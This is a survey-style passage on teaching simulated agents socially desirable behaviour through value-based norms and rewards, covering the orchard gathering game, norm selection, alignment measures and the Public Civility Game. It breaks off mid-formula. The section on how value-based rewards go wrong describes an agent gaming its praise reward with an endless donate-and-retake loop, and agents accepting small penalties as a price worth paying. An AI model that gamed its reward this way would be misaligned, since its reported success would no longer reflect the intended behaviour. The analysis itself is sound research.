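# Learning socially desirable behaviour through value-based norms in multi-agent simulations

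## Background on values, norms and learning agents

Learning socially desirable behaviour through value-based norms is a research topic in artificial intelligence. It concerns software agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions) that share a simulated society. The society has moral values, such as fairness or safety, and norms, such as a ban on taking what others need more. Designers reward an agent for acts that uphold a moral value and penalise it for acts that violate one, and the agent learns how to behave over many attempts. The idea of a value comes from social psychology and the learning method from computer science, and combining them takes some work.

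In a simplified version of the Ethical Gathering Game, two agents move around a small orchard, laid out as a grid, and pick apples, which grow back from time to time. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. One agent is faster, so it gets the apple when both reach for the same one. Either agent can put apples into a box or take them out. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) uses the full game to study sharing between unequal agents.

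### Moral values and norms

A moral value is something that a society holds worth pursuing. Three are enough for the orchard: safety (nobody starves), achievement (an agent gathers plenty for itself) and fairness (the apples end up evenly spread). In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) include achievement, which may not look like a moral value, so that an agent's own goal can be ranked alongside the other values, provided it never comes first.

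Many researchers in this field start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to emotion and hold across situations. He identifies ten broad values, including achievement, security and benevolence, and thinks they are likely to be universal because they help people meet needs that everyone has. The values conflict in a regular pattern. Pursuing one's own success tends to conflict with concern for the welfare of others, and seeking independence and novelty tends to conflict with preserving order and tradition. Each person also ranks the values by importance, and this ranking, called a value ordering, accounts for much of the difference between people's values. The values and their relative importance together make up a value system.

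Only part of this carries over to software, since a program has no feelings for a value to arouse. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper that builds on Schwartz, proposes that a human designer turn each value into a permanent goal, which a situation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. The designer therefore has to decide whether fairness means, for example, that everyone has the same number of apples, or that everyone has at least ten, however the rest are shared out. Osman (2025) points out in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that income inequality alone has many competing formulas.

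A norm prohibits, requires or recommends an action in stated circumstances. In the orchard, for example, a norm might prohibit an agent that holds ten or more apples from taking from the box. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) says that values motivate an actor from within, while norms act from outside, as expectations that members of a society have of each other. Norms are also narrower than values such as fairness, which don't specify an action or a circumstance.

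An agent must be able to break a norm in order to learn to follow it. A designer could stop well-fed agents from taking apples from the box by fitting it with a lid that locks when they reach for it. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* calls this regimentation. It would protect the apples, but the agents could not learn to leave them alone. Ajmeri and colleagues add that an actor may have good reasons for breaking a norm, and should then be able to state them.

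Behaviour can therefore comply with the norms without promoting the values, and vice versa. It is norm-compliant if it breaks no norm in force, and value-aligned if it promotes the moral values in question, whether or not a norm demands it. An agent that never touches the box and hoards forty apples is norm-compliant but does little for fairness. An agent that already holds ten apples, takes an eleventh from the box and carries it to a starving neighbour breaks the norm but promotes safety. A value-based norm is one that a society adopts or judges by how far it promotes the society's moral values. Such norms should make these cases rarer but are unlikely to eliminate them.

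### How one agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards instead of instructions. With only one agent in the orchard, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including where the agent stands, how many apples it holds, which trees have fruit and how full the box is. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, such as stepping left or donating. The orchard then moves to a new state, partly by chance because apples grow back at random, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number such as +1 for picking up an apple. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process if the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

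A *policy* gives, for every state, the probability with which the agent takes each action. To compare policies one needs a score that covers the future as well as the next step. That score is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards that an agent expects from following the policy:

return = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Textbooks call this quantity the "value" of a policy. The word has no moral sense there.)

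The discount factor γ can change which policy is best. Suppose that one policy picks up a single apple at once and then finds nothing more, while another walks for two steps without reward and then picks up an apple on each of the next three. With γ = 0.8, the first policy has a return of 1 and the second has 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 1.56, so walking is better. With γ = 0.5, the second policy's return falls to about 0.44, and it is better to take the near apple. Generosity often means giving up reward now for a later benefit, if the giver gains anything at all, so a low γ makes it harder to learn even before any moral value is introduced.

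The agent does not know the returns at first and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps one estimate for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted best estimate for the new state. It has to try poor actions to find out that they are poor. It learns only what the reward measures. If the only reward is +1 per apple, including apples from the box, an agent with ten apples has no reason to leave the box alone.

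### Several agents

When the second agent is added back, the set-up becomes a *Markov game*. Each agent has its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. The return of an agent's policy therefore depends on the other agents' policies. For example, racing for the middle tree is a good policy for the slow agent only if the quick one is somewhere else.

Agents may also see only part of the state, which researchers call partial observation. An agent that sees the trees but not its neighbour's stock cannot tell whether the neighbour is hungry, so it cannot follow a norm that says to give way to the hungry. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues restrict what agents see to keep the number of states small. Each agent sees its own stock in four rough grades and does not see the other agent's stock.

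If all the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its *best response* is the policy with the highest return. A Nash equilibrium, or *equilibrium* for short, is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Ajmeri and colleagues instead use "equilibrium" to mean a society whose norms and values agree.

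An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than another possible outcome. Suppose two agents each have a spare apple and must decide once, at the same time, whether to put it in the box for the other to use when it next runs short of food. An agent that gives loses 1 and the other gains 3, so if both give, each gains 2. If both keep their apples, each gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, keeping brings 1 more than giving, so both keep and get 0, although each would have gained 2 if both had given.

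The designer can now add a value-based reward, a number that is positive for acts that are good under a moral value and negative for acts that are bad under it. If giving earns an extra 2, each agent gets 1 more by giving than by keeping, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to give. This equilibrium is also *dominant*, meaning that each agent's policy is best whatever the others choose. An agent can learn a dominant policy without working out what the others will do, but most games have no dominant equilibrium.

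### Several objectives at once

So far each agent has received one number per step. With three moral values, a designer can instead use a *reward vector* with one entry for each value. Giving away a spare apple might earn (0, −1, +1), which means nothing for safety, a loss for achievement and a gain for fairness. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning (2024)* recommends this format for societies with many values, because each value can have its own entry. The return is then also a vector, since each entry is discounted and summed separately.

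Vectors are harder to compare than single numbers. In the orchard, a sharing policy has a return of (3, 4, 5) for safety, achievement and fairness, and a keeping policy has (3, 5, 3). The two are equally safe, but the keeper gathers slightly more and the sharer is much fairer. Both policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy can do better than either of them on one objective without doing worse on another. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) compute all the Pareto-optimal policies and let people choose among them, but an agent that has to act without asking needs a rule for making that choice.

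One such rule, the *lexicographic order*, compares the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words. The other common rule, the *weighted sum* (or linear scalarisation), multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results.

| Rule | Sharing policy (3, 4, 5) | Keeping policy (3, 5, 3) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic: safety, then achievement, then fairness | 3, then 4 | 3, then 5 | Keeping |
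| Lexicographic: fairness first | 5 | 3 | Sharing |
| Weighted sum with weights 4, 3, 2 | 34 | 33 | Sharing |
| Weighted sum with weights 4, 3, 1 | 29 | 30 | Keeping |

The weights in the third row (4, 3 and 2) rank safety above achievement and achievement above fairness, as those in the first row do, but they favour the other policy. The order of the weights alone therefore does not determine which policy is favoured. The keeping policy scores 1 higher on achievement and 2 lower on fairness, so it wins only if achievement weighs more than twice as much as fairness. The threshold would be different in an orchard with different returns.

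Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on a minor objective makes up for any loss on a major one. A lexicographic order does not allow this, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards (2025)* identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent such preferences. Where the available policies are known, suitable weights may still exist, as they do in the fourth row. Searching for these weights is called ethical embedding.

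Under a strict lexicographic order, a tiny advantage on the first objective outweighs everything below it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (2022)* defines a softer version that eliminates policies in rounds. The first round keeps every policy whose return on the first objective is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The second round keeps those remaining policies that are close to the best on the second objective, and so on down the list. With a tolerance of zero, this is the plain lexicographic order. If the objectives are ranked fairness, safety, achievement, and the tolerance on fairness is 2, both orchard policies pass the first round and tie on safety, so the keeping policy is selected for its higher achievement.

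Psychology does not settle whether agents should follow a strict order of values or weigh them against each other. Schwartz says that people order their values by importance, which sounds lexicographic, but he also says that trade-offs among competing values guide what they do, which sounds more like weighing. Researchers who adopt a strict order are therefore making their own choice about how moral priorities should work, though it is a defensible one, particularly for something like safety.

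### Why researchers use simulations

Agents that learn by trial and error in the orchard may steal or starve, but in a simulation these errors harm no real people. An experimenter can also rerun the orchard from the same starting state, change only the value ordering, and see whether the behaviour changes, which is impossible with a human society. Osman describes practical uses along these lines, such as training firefighters in their department's values and comparing anti-poverty policies in a model. In that model, policies that experts had classed as hostile to the poor led to greater inequality.

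Designers can sometimes work out the best outcome before the agents learn anything. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed the equilibrium they wanted in the gathering game in advance, so they could check the learned policies against it. Such calculations quickly become difficult. For a single agent with several values, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that the computation their method needs grows exponentially with the number of values. A computed optimum is also optimal only by the designer's own definition of fairness or safety, because the designer uses that definition both to set the rewards and to score the results.

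Two questions remain for any such experiment: whether an agent learns what the values prescribe, and whether the test shows what it has learned. With safety first, then achievement, then fairness, the values prescribe the keeping policy, but a designer who chose the weights 4, 3 and 2 would train the agent to share. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, report that their simulated car behaves differently depending on the ordering of safety, achievement and comfort, so an observer can learn something about the ordering by watching the car. But if the orchard offered only the sharing policy, with (3, 4, 5), and a lazy policy, with (2, 3, 1), every ordering would favour sharing. An agent that shared would pass the test, but the result would not show which ordering it had learned, or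 whether it had learned one at all.

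## What makes a norm value-based

A norm counts as value-based only once someone has established which values it promotes. Suppose a norm bans agents holding ten or more apples from taking more from the box. To decide whether the ban promotes fairness, and by how much, a designer can rely on their own understanding of it, or simulate the orchard with and without it and compare the results. The two methods can give different answers.

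### Declaring what a norm promotes

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to specify how each norm relates to each value. A norm *promotes* a value if its goal supports that value and *demotes* it if its goal works against that value. The designer records this as a number from −1 (total demotion) to 1 (total promotion), with 0 for a norm unrelated to the value. In their example of airport border control, a norm that lets every passenger cross freely gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, while a norm that makes every passenger register a passport gets the reverse.

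Later versions of the method derive these numbers from judgements of actions, which makes the numbers easier to keep consistent. For each value, the designer scores how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to refrain from it, again between −1 and 1. To find how much an obligation to perform the action promotes the value, the designer subtracts the second score from the first and halves the result. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. Suppose the designer, judging by fairness, gives −0.8 to taking from the box while holding ten apples and 0.4 to leaving the box alone. An obligation to take would score (−0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.6, so the prohibition scores 0.6.

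### Selecting a set of norms

A society usually needs several norms, but some conflict with each other and some make others redundant. For example, free crossing is incompatible with compulsory passport registration, and a form for all passengers makes a separate form for visitors redundant. Serramia and colleagues call a set of norms *sound* if it has no such conflicts or redundancies. Their program searches for a sound set that covers as many candidate norms as possible, costs little and supports the values that the society ranks highest. They suggest using it for Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public consultation on new laws, which had collected 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017.

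The search is feasible with 5,000 candidate norms. The median solving time was 199 seconds without values and 227 seconds with randomly assigned values. These tests used artificial norms, so they don't show whether people would approve of the program's choices.

To compare sets of norms, the program needs a number for each value, and the society supplies only a ranking. Serramia (2018), in *Ethics in norm decision making*, converts the ranking into utilities with this formula:

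u(vᵢ) = 1 + u(vᵢ₊₁) + u(vᵢ₊₂) + … + u(vₙ)

Here v₁ is the most important value and vₙ the least. The utility of a value is therefore 1 more than the sum of the utilities of all lower-ranked values. A norm's utility is the sum of the utilities of the values it supports.

With three values, the lowest gets a utility of 1, the middle one gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the top one gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A norm that serves only the top value scores 4 and beats a norm that serves both of the others, which scores 3. The top value outweighs the rest combined for any number of values, because each utility is 1 more than the sum of all the utilities below it.

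The formula in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* adds only the utilities of the values *immediately* below, and it replaces the 1 with a random number between 0 and 1, chosen separately for each value to prevent ties. With three values in a line, a norm for the top value then beats a norm for both of the others only if the top value's random number is larger than the lowest value's. If both numbers come from the same distribution, the chance of that is no better than one half.

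### When minor norms add up

Even the formula that adds up all the lower utilities protects the top value only when one norm competes with one other. A single norm serving the top value has a utility of 4, while three norms serving the middle value total 6 and five serving the lowest value total 5. If the top-value norm is incompatible with either group, the program drops it. The outcome then depends on how many norms of each kind are on the list of candidates, which is unrelated to how important the values are.

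Scoring actions first does not solve this problem. It multiplies each utility by the degree of promotion and then sums the results over all the norms, so three norms that fully promote the middle value still total 6.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, acknowledge that the 2018 utilities can favour values that many norms support. They replace the sum with a lexicographic comparison. The designer now states only whether a norm promotes a value, not how much, and the method sorts the norms into classes by the values they promote. The better of two sets of norms is the one with more norms from the top class. If they tie, the comparison moves to the next class.

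Their airport example has one norm that lets everyone cross freely and six that impose checks, such as showing a passport or filling in a customs form. The society ranks free movement above safety. Under the 2018 utilities, free crossing scores 2 and a set of three compatible checks scores 3, so the checks rank higher. Under the lexicographic comparison, free crossing ranks higher because no number of checks can make up for a missing norm from the top class.

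The example leaves out demotion, which makes the older method look a little worse than it is. If each check also fully demotes free movement, as in the 2018 border example, a check scores 1 − 2 = −1 and free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, so free crossing also wins under the older method. The bias remains a problem when the minor norms don't demote the top value.

Standard optimisation software works with numbers, so Serramia and colleagues turn the lexicographic order back into weights. Each norm weighs 1 more than all the candidate norms in lower classes put together. At the airport, each check weighs 1 and free crossing weighs 7. If there were three values, with one norm for the top value, three for the middle one and one for the lowest, the weights per norm would be 8, 2 and 1, and the four lower norms together would weigh only 7. Serramia and colleagues prove that maximising the total weight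 always selects a set that the lexicographic order ranks highest.

These weights are valid only for this list of candidate norms. If someone proposes a fourth norm for the middle value, the weight of the top norm has to rise from 8 to 10. The weights also grow quickly. With ten values and nine norms for each, a norm for the top value would need a weight of a billion.

A strict order also has consequences that a society may not want. Even a slight preference for free movement over safety leads to an open border with no checks. If people rank the two values equally, all seven norms fall into one class and the choice again depends on the number of norms, so three checks are preferred to free crossing. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, presents both the quantitative and the qualitative method. The choice between them depends on whether many small benefits should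 ever outweigh one large loss.

### Measuring a norm by its outcomes

Sierra et al. (2021) take a consequentialist view, in which values are standards for judging how good a state of the world is. A norm is aligned with a value if it leads to states that are better by that value's standard, regardless of the intent behind it.

Barez and Torr (2023) build on this idea in *Measuring Value Alignment*. They consider every path, or sequence of states, that can occur under a norm. For each step along a path, they record how much better or worse the new state is for the value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The norm's alignment is the average change per step, averaged again over all the paths.

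Barez and Torr illustrate this with a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. A norm to drive slowly at all times keeps the car in the safe state, so its alignment with safety is 0. A norm to drive fast when it is safe allows a path from safe to unsafe to accident, with losses of 0.2 and then 0.4, an average change of −0.3 per step. They report an alignment of about −0.22 for this norm over four possible paths, but spell out only this one. By this measure, driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

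The result is sensible, but averaging the changes can mislead. A car that stays wrecked after a crash doesn't change any further, so every additional step counts as 0. If the simulation ran for six steps instead of two, the average for the crash would shrink from −0.3 to −0.1, and fast driving would look less dangerous only because the simulation lasted longer. The formula also treats all paths as equally likely, which Barez and Torr describe as a simplification. They add that the method has not been empirically validated.

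Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score the final state instead of the changes. For each value, the designer writes a function that gives every state a score between −1 and 1. The alignment of a set of norms is the expected score of a simulation's final state, which they estimate from many runs. They then use a search algorithm to look for the norms with the highest alignment.

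Their test case is a simulated society of 200 agents, each of which starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. The agents pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. At every step, the simulation sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40. Four norms regulate the society:

- the tax rate for each group
- the share of the fund that each group gets back
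- the probability of catching an evader, which can be at most one half
- the fine for evaders who are caught

These norms have twelve adjustable numbers in total. A genetic algorithm searches for their values by starting with random settings, selecting those with better alignment, combining them into new ones and repeating the process.

Montes and Sierra define equality as 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has everything. They define fairness as the punishment of evaders, measured as 2 × the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group − 1. Before any taxation, wealth is spread uniformly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about 1/3, so equality starts at about 0.33. About one fifth of the evaders start in the poorest group by chance, so fairness starts at about −0.6.

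Montes and Sierra report that equality and fairness are uncorrelated goals and that different tax strategies achieve them. The norms that best promote equality are therefore not the best ones for fairness, even though both values seem to support the same kind of tax policy.

They also define a combined score for a designer who wants both values. It is the product of the two scores, with a minus sign in front if both are negative. The untaxed society scores about 0.33 × −0.6 = −0.2. Suppose a set of norms removes nearly all the inequality but leaves the same proportion of evaders in the poorest group. Equality rises to almost 1, but the combined score falls to about −0.6. As long as fairness is negative, the search penalises gains in equality. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) avoids such a product by treating each value as a separate objective and optimising all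 of them at once, whether or not they are compatible. It also allows for groups of agents with different values.

Simulation can reveal interactions between norms that a sum of declared scores leaves out. In the tax society, the size of the fine makes no difference if the probability of catching an evader is zero. Serramia's formula doesn't capture this because it gives each norm a fixed score whatever the other norms are. Montes and Sierra instead calculate each norm's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

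### Can a declared list be trusted?

Montes and Sierra object that the 2018 and 2020 selection methods accept the designer's list of which norms promote which values without further justification. They argue that only outcomes can show whether a norm supports a value. They also point out that a value's meaning depends on context. For example, equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing the housework at home.

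The ban on taking from the box shows how a list can go wrong. In a lean season, the ban promotes safety because it saves apples for an agent that would otherwise starve. In a season of plenty, nobody needs those apples, so the ban doesn't affect safety. If a starving agent is too far away to reach the box, the ban demotes safety because it forbids other agents from using the apples to rescue it. A single safety score for the ban would therefore be wrong in at least two of these cases.

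One reply is that the designer can write narrower norms, such as a ban with an exception for rescues, and score each separately. This helps in the circumstances the designer has thought of. The 2020 method also requires less of the designer, who only has to say yes or no and so can't get the degree wrong, but can still say yes by mistake.

A better reply is that measuring outcomes also relies on the designer's judgement. Montes and Sierra say that the designer decides what each value means in a particular system. Their fairness score depends only on which group the evaders are in, so a society in which every evader was a penny poorer than everyone else would get the maximum score. Many people would not call that a punishment, and some would say that fairness in taxation is about something else.

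The simulated agents can also be unrealistic. To keep the example simple, Montes and Sierra made the evaders try to evade at every step, whatever the fine. Fines therefore punish evaders without deterring them, and the best norms might be quite different in a society where high fines deterred people.

A declared list has the advantage that anyone can read it and dispute an entry, and it doesn't require a simulator. Designers could reasonably use a list to choose candidate norms, then simulate those norms to find incorrect entries. If the list and the simulation disagree, either may be wrong.

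### Compliance and alignment

As in the orchard, an act can comply with a norm without promoting a value, or promote a value without complying with a norm. Suppose masks are compulsory on a train during a pandemic, and the value in question is health. Some of the examples below come from Ajmeri and colleagues.

| | Promotes health | Does not promote health |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies with the norm** | A passenger with a cough wears a mask in a full carriage | A traveller gets vaccinated only because an outdated rule still demands it after the pandemic |
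| **Breaks the norm** | A passenger takes off the mask to resuscitate someone | A passenger with a cough leaves the mask off in a full carriage |

Whether an act is value-aligned also depends on whose values are meant. Ajmeri and colleagues mention a person who gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it. During a pandemic, that person may be following a norm and promoting one of society's values while acting against their own. Experimenters who report value-aligned behaviour should therefore say whether the values are the agent's or the society's.

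Counting how often agents obey a norm also does not show whether the norm is value-based. If 95% of the passengers wear masks, they may care about infecting others or they may be afraid of a fine. Ajmeri and colleagues note that existing measures do not distinguish compliance due to an internalised norm from compliance due to fear of sanctions. The difference would show if the inspectors left the train. In a simulation, an experimenter can remove the sanction and count again. But it is hard to say what internalising a norm would mean for an agent that avoids the box because its reward included a penalty.

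Ajmeri and colleagues want to measure misalignment more directly and use the results to bring a society into *value-norm equilibrium*, in which its norms agree with its members' values. They suggest looking for repeated violations, open challenges to a norm and loss of trust in institutions. A single violation may be noise, but a pattern suggests that the norm no longer matches the members' values. The society can then revise the norm, for example by dropping the outdated vaccination rule, or its members can reflect on their values and perhaps rank them differently.

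Both processes take time. If norms change too slowly, they become irrelevant, and if they change too quickly, people can no longer coordinate. Ajmeri and colleagues also think that a society can function well without a perfect equilibrium, and that some disobedience may be desirable.

Ajmeri and colleagues present a research agenda with six open challenges, including how to represent norms and values in a common form and how to find the point at which misalignment should trigger a change. They do not provide a working measure or test one on simulated agents.

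Their idea of equilibrium also does not guarantee that the norms are good. Because values can change to fit norms as well as the reverse, a society can reach equilibrium by giving up a value that its norms neglect. If the agents in the orchard stopped caring whether their neighbours starved, a norm that let them starve would no longer conflict with anyone's values.

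## Turning norms and values into rewards

An agent can't learn from a norm or a value until someone turns it into numbers. In the orchard, a designer has to decide how much reward an agent loses for taking from the box when it already holds ten apples, and how much, if any, it gains for giving an apple away. Some designers add these amounts to the reward the agent gets for its own task, while others shrink the task reward when the agent behaves badly.

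### Penalties and praise

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes a moral value by a set of norms that promote it and a score E, between −1 and 1, for how much each action promotes or demotes it. The norms and scores must be consistent, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory action must have a score of zero or more.

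The norms give rise to the *normative reward*, which only punishes. The agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks, whether it does something forbidden or neglects a duty that it could have carried out:

R_N(s, a) = −(number of norms that action a breaks in state s)

The scores give rise to the *evaluative reward*, which only praises:

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

The ethical reward is the sum R_N + R_E. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give both parts the same weight because they consider them equally important.

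Suppose a designer scores donating an apple 1, taking from the box −0.8 and stripping a tree bare −0.3, and the only norm forbids agents with ten or more apples to take from the box. An agent with that many apples then gets 1 for donating and −1 for taking. It gets 0 for stripping the tree, because no norm forbids this and the formula turns negative scores into 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave such acts unpunished to avoid restricting the agent further.

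The two parts are separate because some acts, such as charity, are good but not obligatory (philosophers call them *supererogatory*). If every good act were a duty, an agent that kept its spare apple would be breaking a norm. With two parts, the reward function can reward the agent for giving the apple away without penalising it for keeping the apple.

Keeping penalties and praise separate also makes it possible to check what an agent has learned. A policy counts as ethical only if it never incurs a penalty and collects the most praise possible. If the two were recorded only as a single total, praise for a later gift could offset the penalty for a theft, and the theft would not show. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that an agent can still safely maximise the sum if at least one policy meets both conditions. The highest possible sum is then zero penalties plus the maximum praise, and only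 a policy that achieves both can reach it.

The proviso excludes some difficult cases. The well-fed agent that could rescue a starving neighbour with an apple from the box would lose 1 for taking the apple and gain 1 a little later for giving it away. Discounting makes the later gain worth less than the loss, so the agent lets the neighbour starve. No policy in this case both obeys the norm and earns the most praise, so the proof doesn't apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside on the grounds that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side.

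### The Public Civility Game

*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced a small game to test an earlier form of this scheme. Two agents cross a grid to reach their destinations, each three steps away. A piece of garbage lies on one of six cells along their way, chosen at random. At each tick, an agent can move forward, left or right, or push garbage directly in front of it in one of those directions. The garbage may end up at the side of the path, in a bin or on top of the other agent, which hurts that agent. A day ends when both agents have arrived, or after 20 ticks.

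For its own task, an agent gets 20 on arrival, −1 for every tick before that, and a further −3 whenever garbage hits it. The value of civility adds a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent, a reward of 10 for putting it in a bin, and nothing for pushing it to the side.

The agents learned by Q-learning under three sets of rewards, with 300 runs for each set:

| Rewards | Average ticks to arrive | Days on which an agent gets hurt | Garbage ends up at the side | Garbage ends up in a bin |
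|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| Own task and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Own task, penalty and praise | 4.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ends the violence, but the agents are as likely to leave the garbage at the side as to put it in a bin. They use the bin every time only when they also receive praise. Nearly all the extra time comes from obeying the norm. Praise adds another 0.03 ticks on average, which is within the margin of error.

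Without value-based rewards, an agent gets a higher return by being uncivil, whatever the other agent does. Each gets 5.30 if both are civil and 5.45 if neither is. If only one is civil, it gets 4.37 and the other gets 6.38. Unlike the agents with the spare apples, both are slightly better off if neither is civil, so they would have no selfish reason to agree on civility even if they could make the agreement binding. The returns don't include any benefit from a clean street, so the designer has to provide the reward for keeping it clean.

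The version Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used in 2022 has only one learner. The other agent walks a fixed course, except that half the time it stands still at the start. The penalty and the praise are now 1 each, and the designer multiplies both by a weight before adding them to the task reward. With a weight of 7.1, the learner settled within 1,500 episodes on taking the garbage to the bin.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that environments for training moral agents often mirror the assumptions of the methods they support. The Public Civility Game has one norm, one praiseworthy act and a policy that satisfies both, as the proof requires. The results therefore confirm that the method works where its assumptions hold, but don't show how often they hold.

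### How value-based rewards go wrong

If praise is worth having, an agent may create occasions for it. Suppose that donating an apple always earns 1, and that an agent with nine apples puts one in the box, takes it out again and repeats this forever. It never breaks the norm, which applies only from ten apples upwards, and taking the apple back earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, its praise adds up to

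1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

An agent that donates once and leaves the apple there gets a reward of 1. The neighbour gains nothing from the loop, but it fits the definition of an ethical policy better, because such a policy must earn as much praise as possible.

The designer could give a reward of −1 for taking an apple back. An agent repeating the loop would then earn 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, so a single donation would be better. But this would also punish hungry agents for taking apples they need. A more precise remedy is to praise only donations from agents that hold more than ten apples. An agent with eleven apples would have ten left after donating, and would break the norm if it took the apple back. The 2020 scheme allows such conditions because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues score an action together with its circumstances, but the designer still has to notice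 the loop before adding the condition.

Neither paper discusses such loops. This one cannot occur in the Public Civility Game because there is only one piece of garbage each day and the agents cannot take it out of the bin.

A penalty that is too small becomes a price worth paying. These are the returns that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculated for the 2022 game, with the totals for a weight of 4 added:

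| Policy | Own task | Penalty and praise | Total with weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the garbage away, even onto the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | 2.67 |
| Push it away without hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.91 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.55 |

With a weight of 4, hitting the other agent is still the best policy, even though the agent is penalised for it. Discounting makes the problem worse, because the praise comes late. With the discount factor of 0.7 used here, a reward of 1 on the fifth step is worth only 0.24 at the start. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest weight that makes the civil policy best, rather than guessing it. In this game, that weight is just above 7.

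A penalty that is too large can stop the agent from doing its task. Suppose a walk to work is worth 5 to an agent and carries a 1% risk of an accidental collision. A penalty of 10 for collisions reduces the value of the walk by 0.1, so the agent sets off. A penalty of 1,000 reduces it by 10, so the agent stays at home. This doesn't happen in the Public Civility Game, where the agent can always avoid hitting anyone, and the civil policy remains the best at any weight above 7. If every route carried some risk, staying at home would be the only way to avoid all penalties, but it would earn no praise. Again no policy would meet both conditions, so the proof would not apply.

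### Scaling the task reward

An older design takes its moral judgements from a text classifier. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip in which Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not. Given a description of an action, the classifier estimates how far the action conforms to social norms. They call it a *normative prior* because it exists before the agent starts learning its task.

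They warn that a sum of rewards is hard to tune and may produce an agent that neither behaves well nor does its job. Two of their agents instead multiply the task reward by the classifier's output. A third agent learns from the task reward alone but uses the classifier to re-rank the available actions before choosing one.

In one test world, a post office clerk earns rewards for stamping forms and loses the chance of one reward whenever it helps someone. The two agents that multiply task reward by approval learned to help hardly anyone, because helping earns no task reward and so the product is zero however much approval it gets. The agent that re-ranks its actions helped much more often but achieved only about 40% of the highest task score.

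The classifier was also unreliable outside the comic. On average, it was more confident that annoying one's teammates was normative (0.345) than that it was not (0.218), but more confident that walking south was not normative (0.365) than that it was (0.279). In a world where a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, two of three sets of descriptions led the agent to behave well, but the third led it to mix acceptable and unacceptable actions.

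*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) also scales the task reward, but the scaling depends on the agent's past behaviour as well. It combines mandatory rules, which people write, with social norms, which a program learns from examples. If the agent chooses an action that a mandatory rule forbids, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead. This is regimentation, like the locking lid on the apple box. The agent can break social norms, and must do so where they conflict with the rules.

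The agent has a *reputation* w between 0 and 1. At each step, the system measures how far the chosen action is from the nearest action that the rules allow, and how far it is from the nearest one that the social norms allow. It converts each distance d into an alignment score, max((τ − d)/τ, 0), where τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. The lower of the two scores is δ, and the new reputation is

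w′ = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

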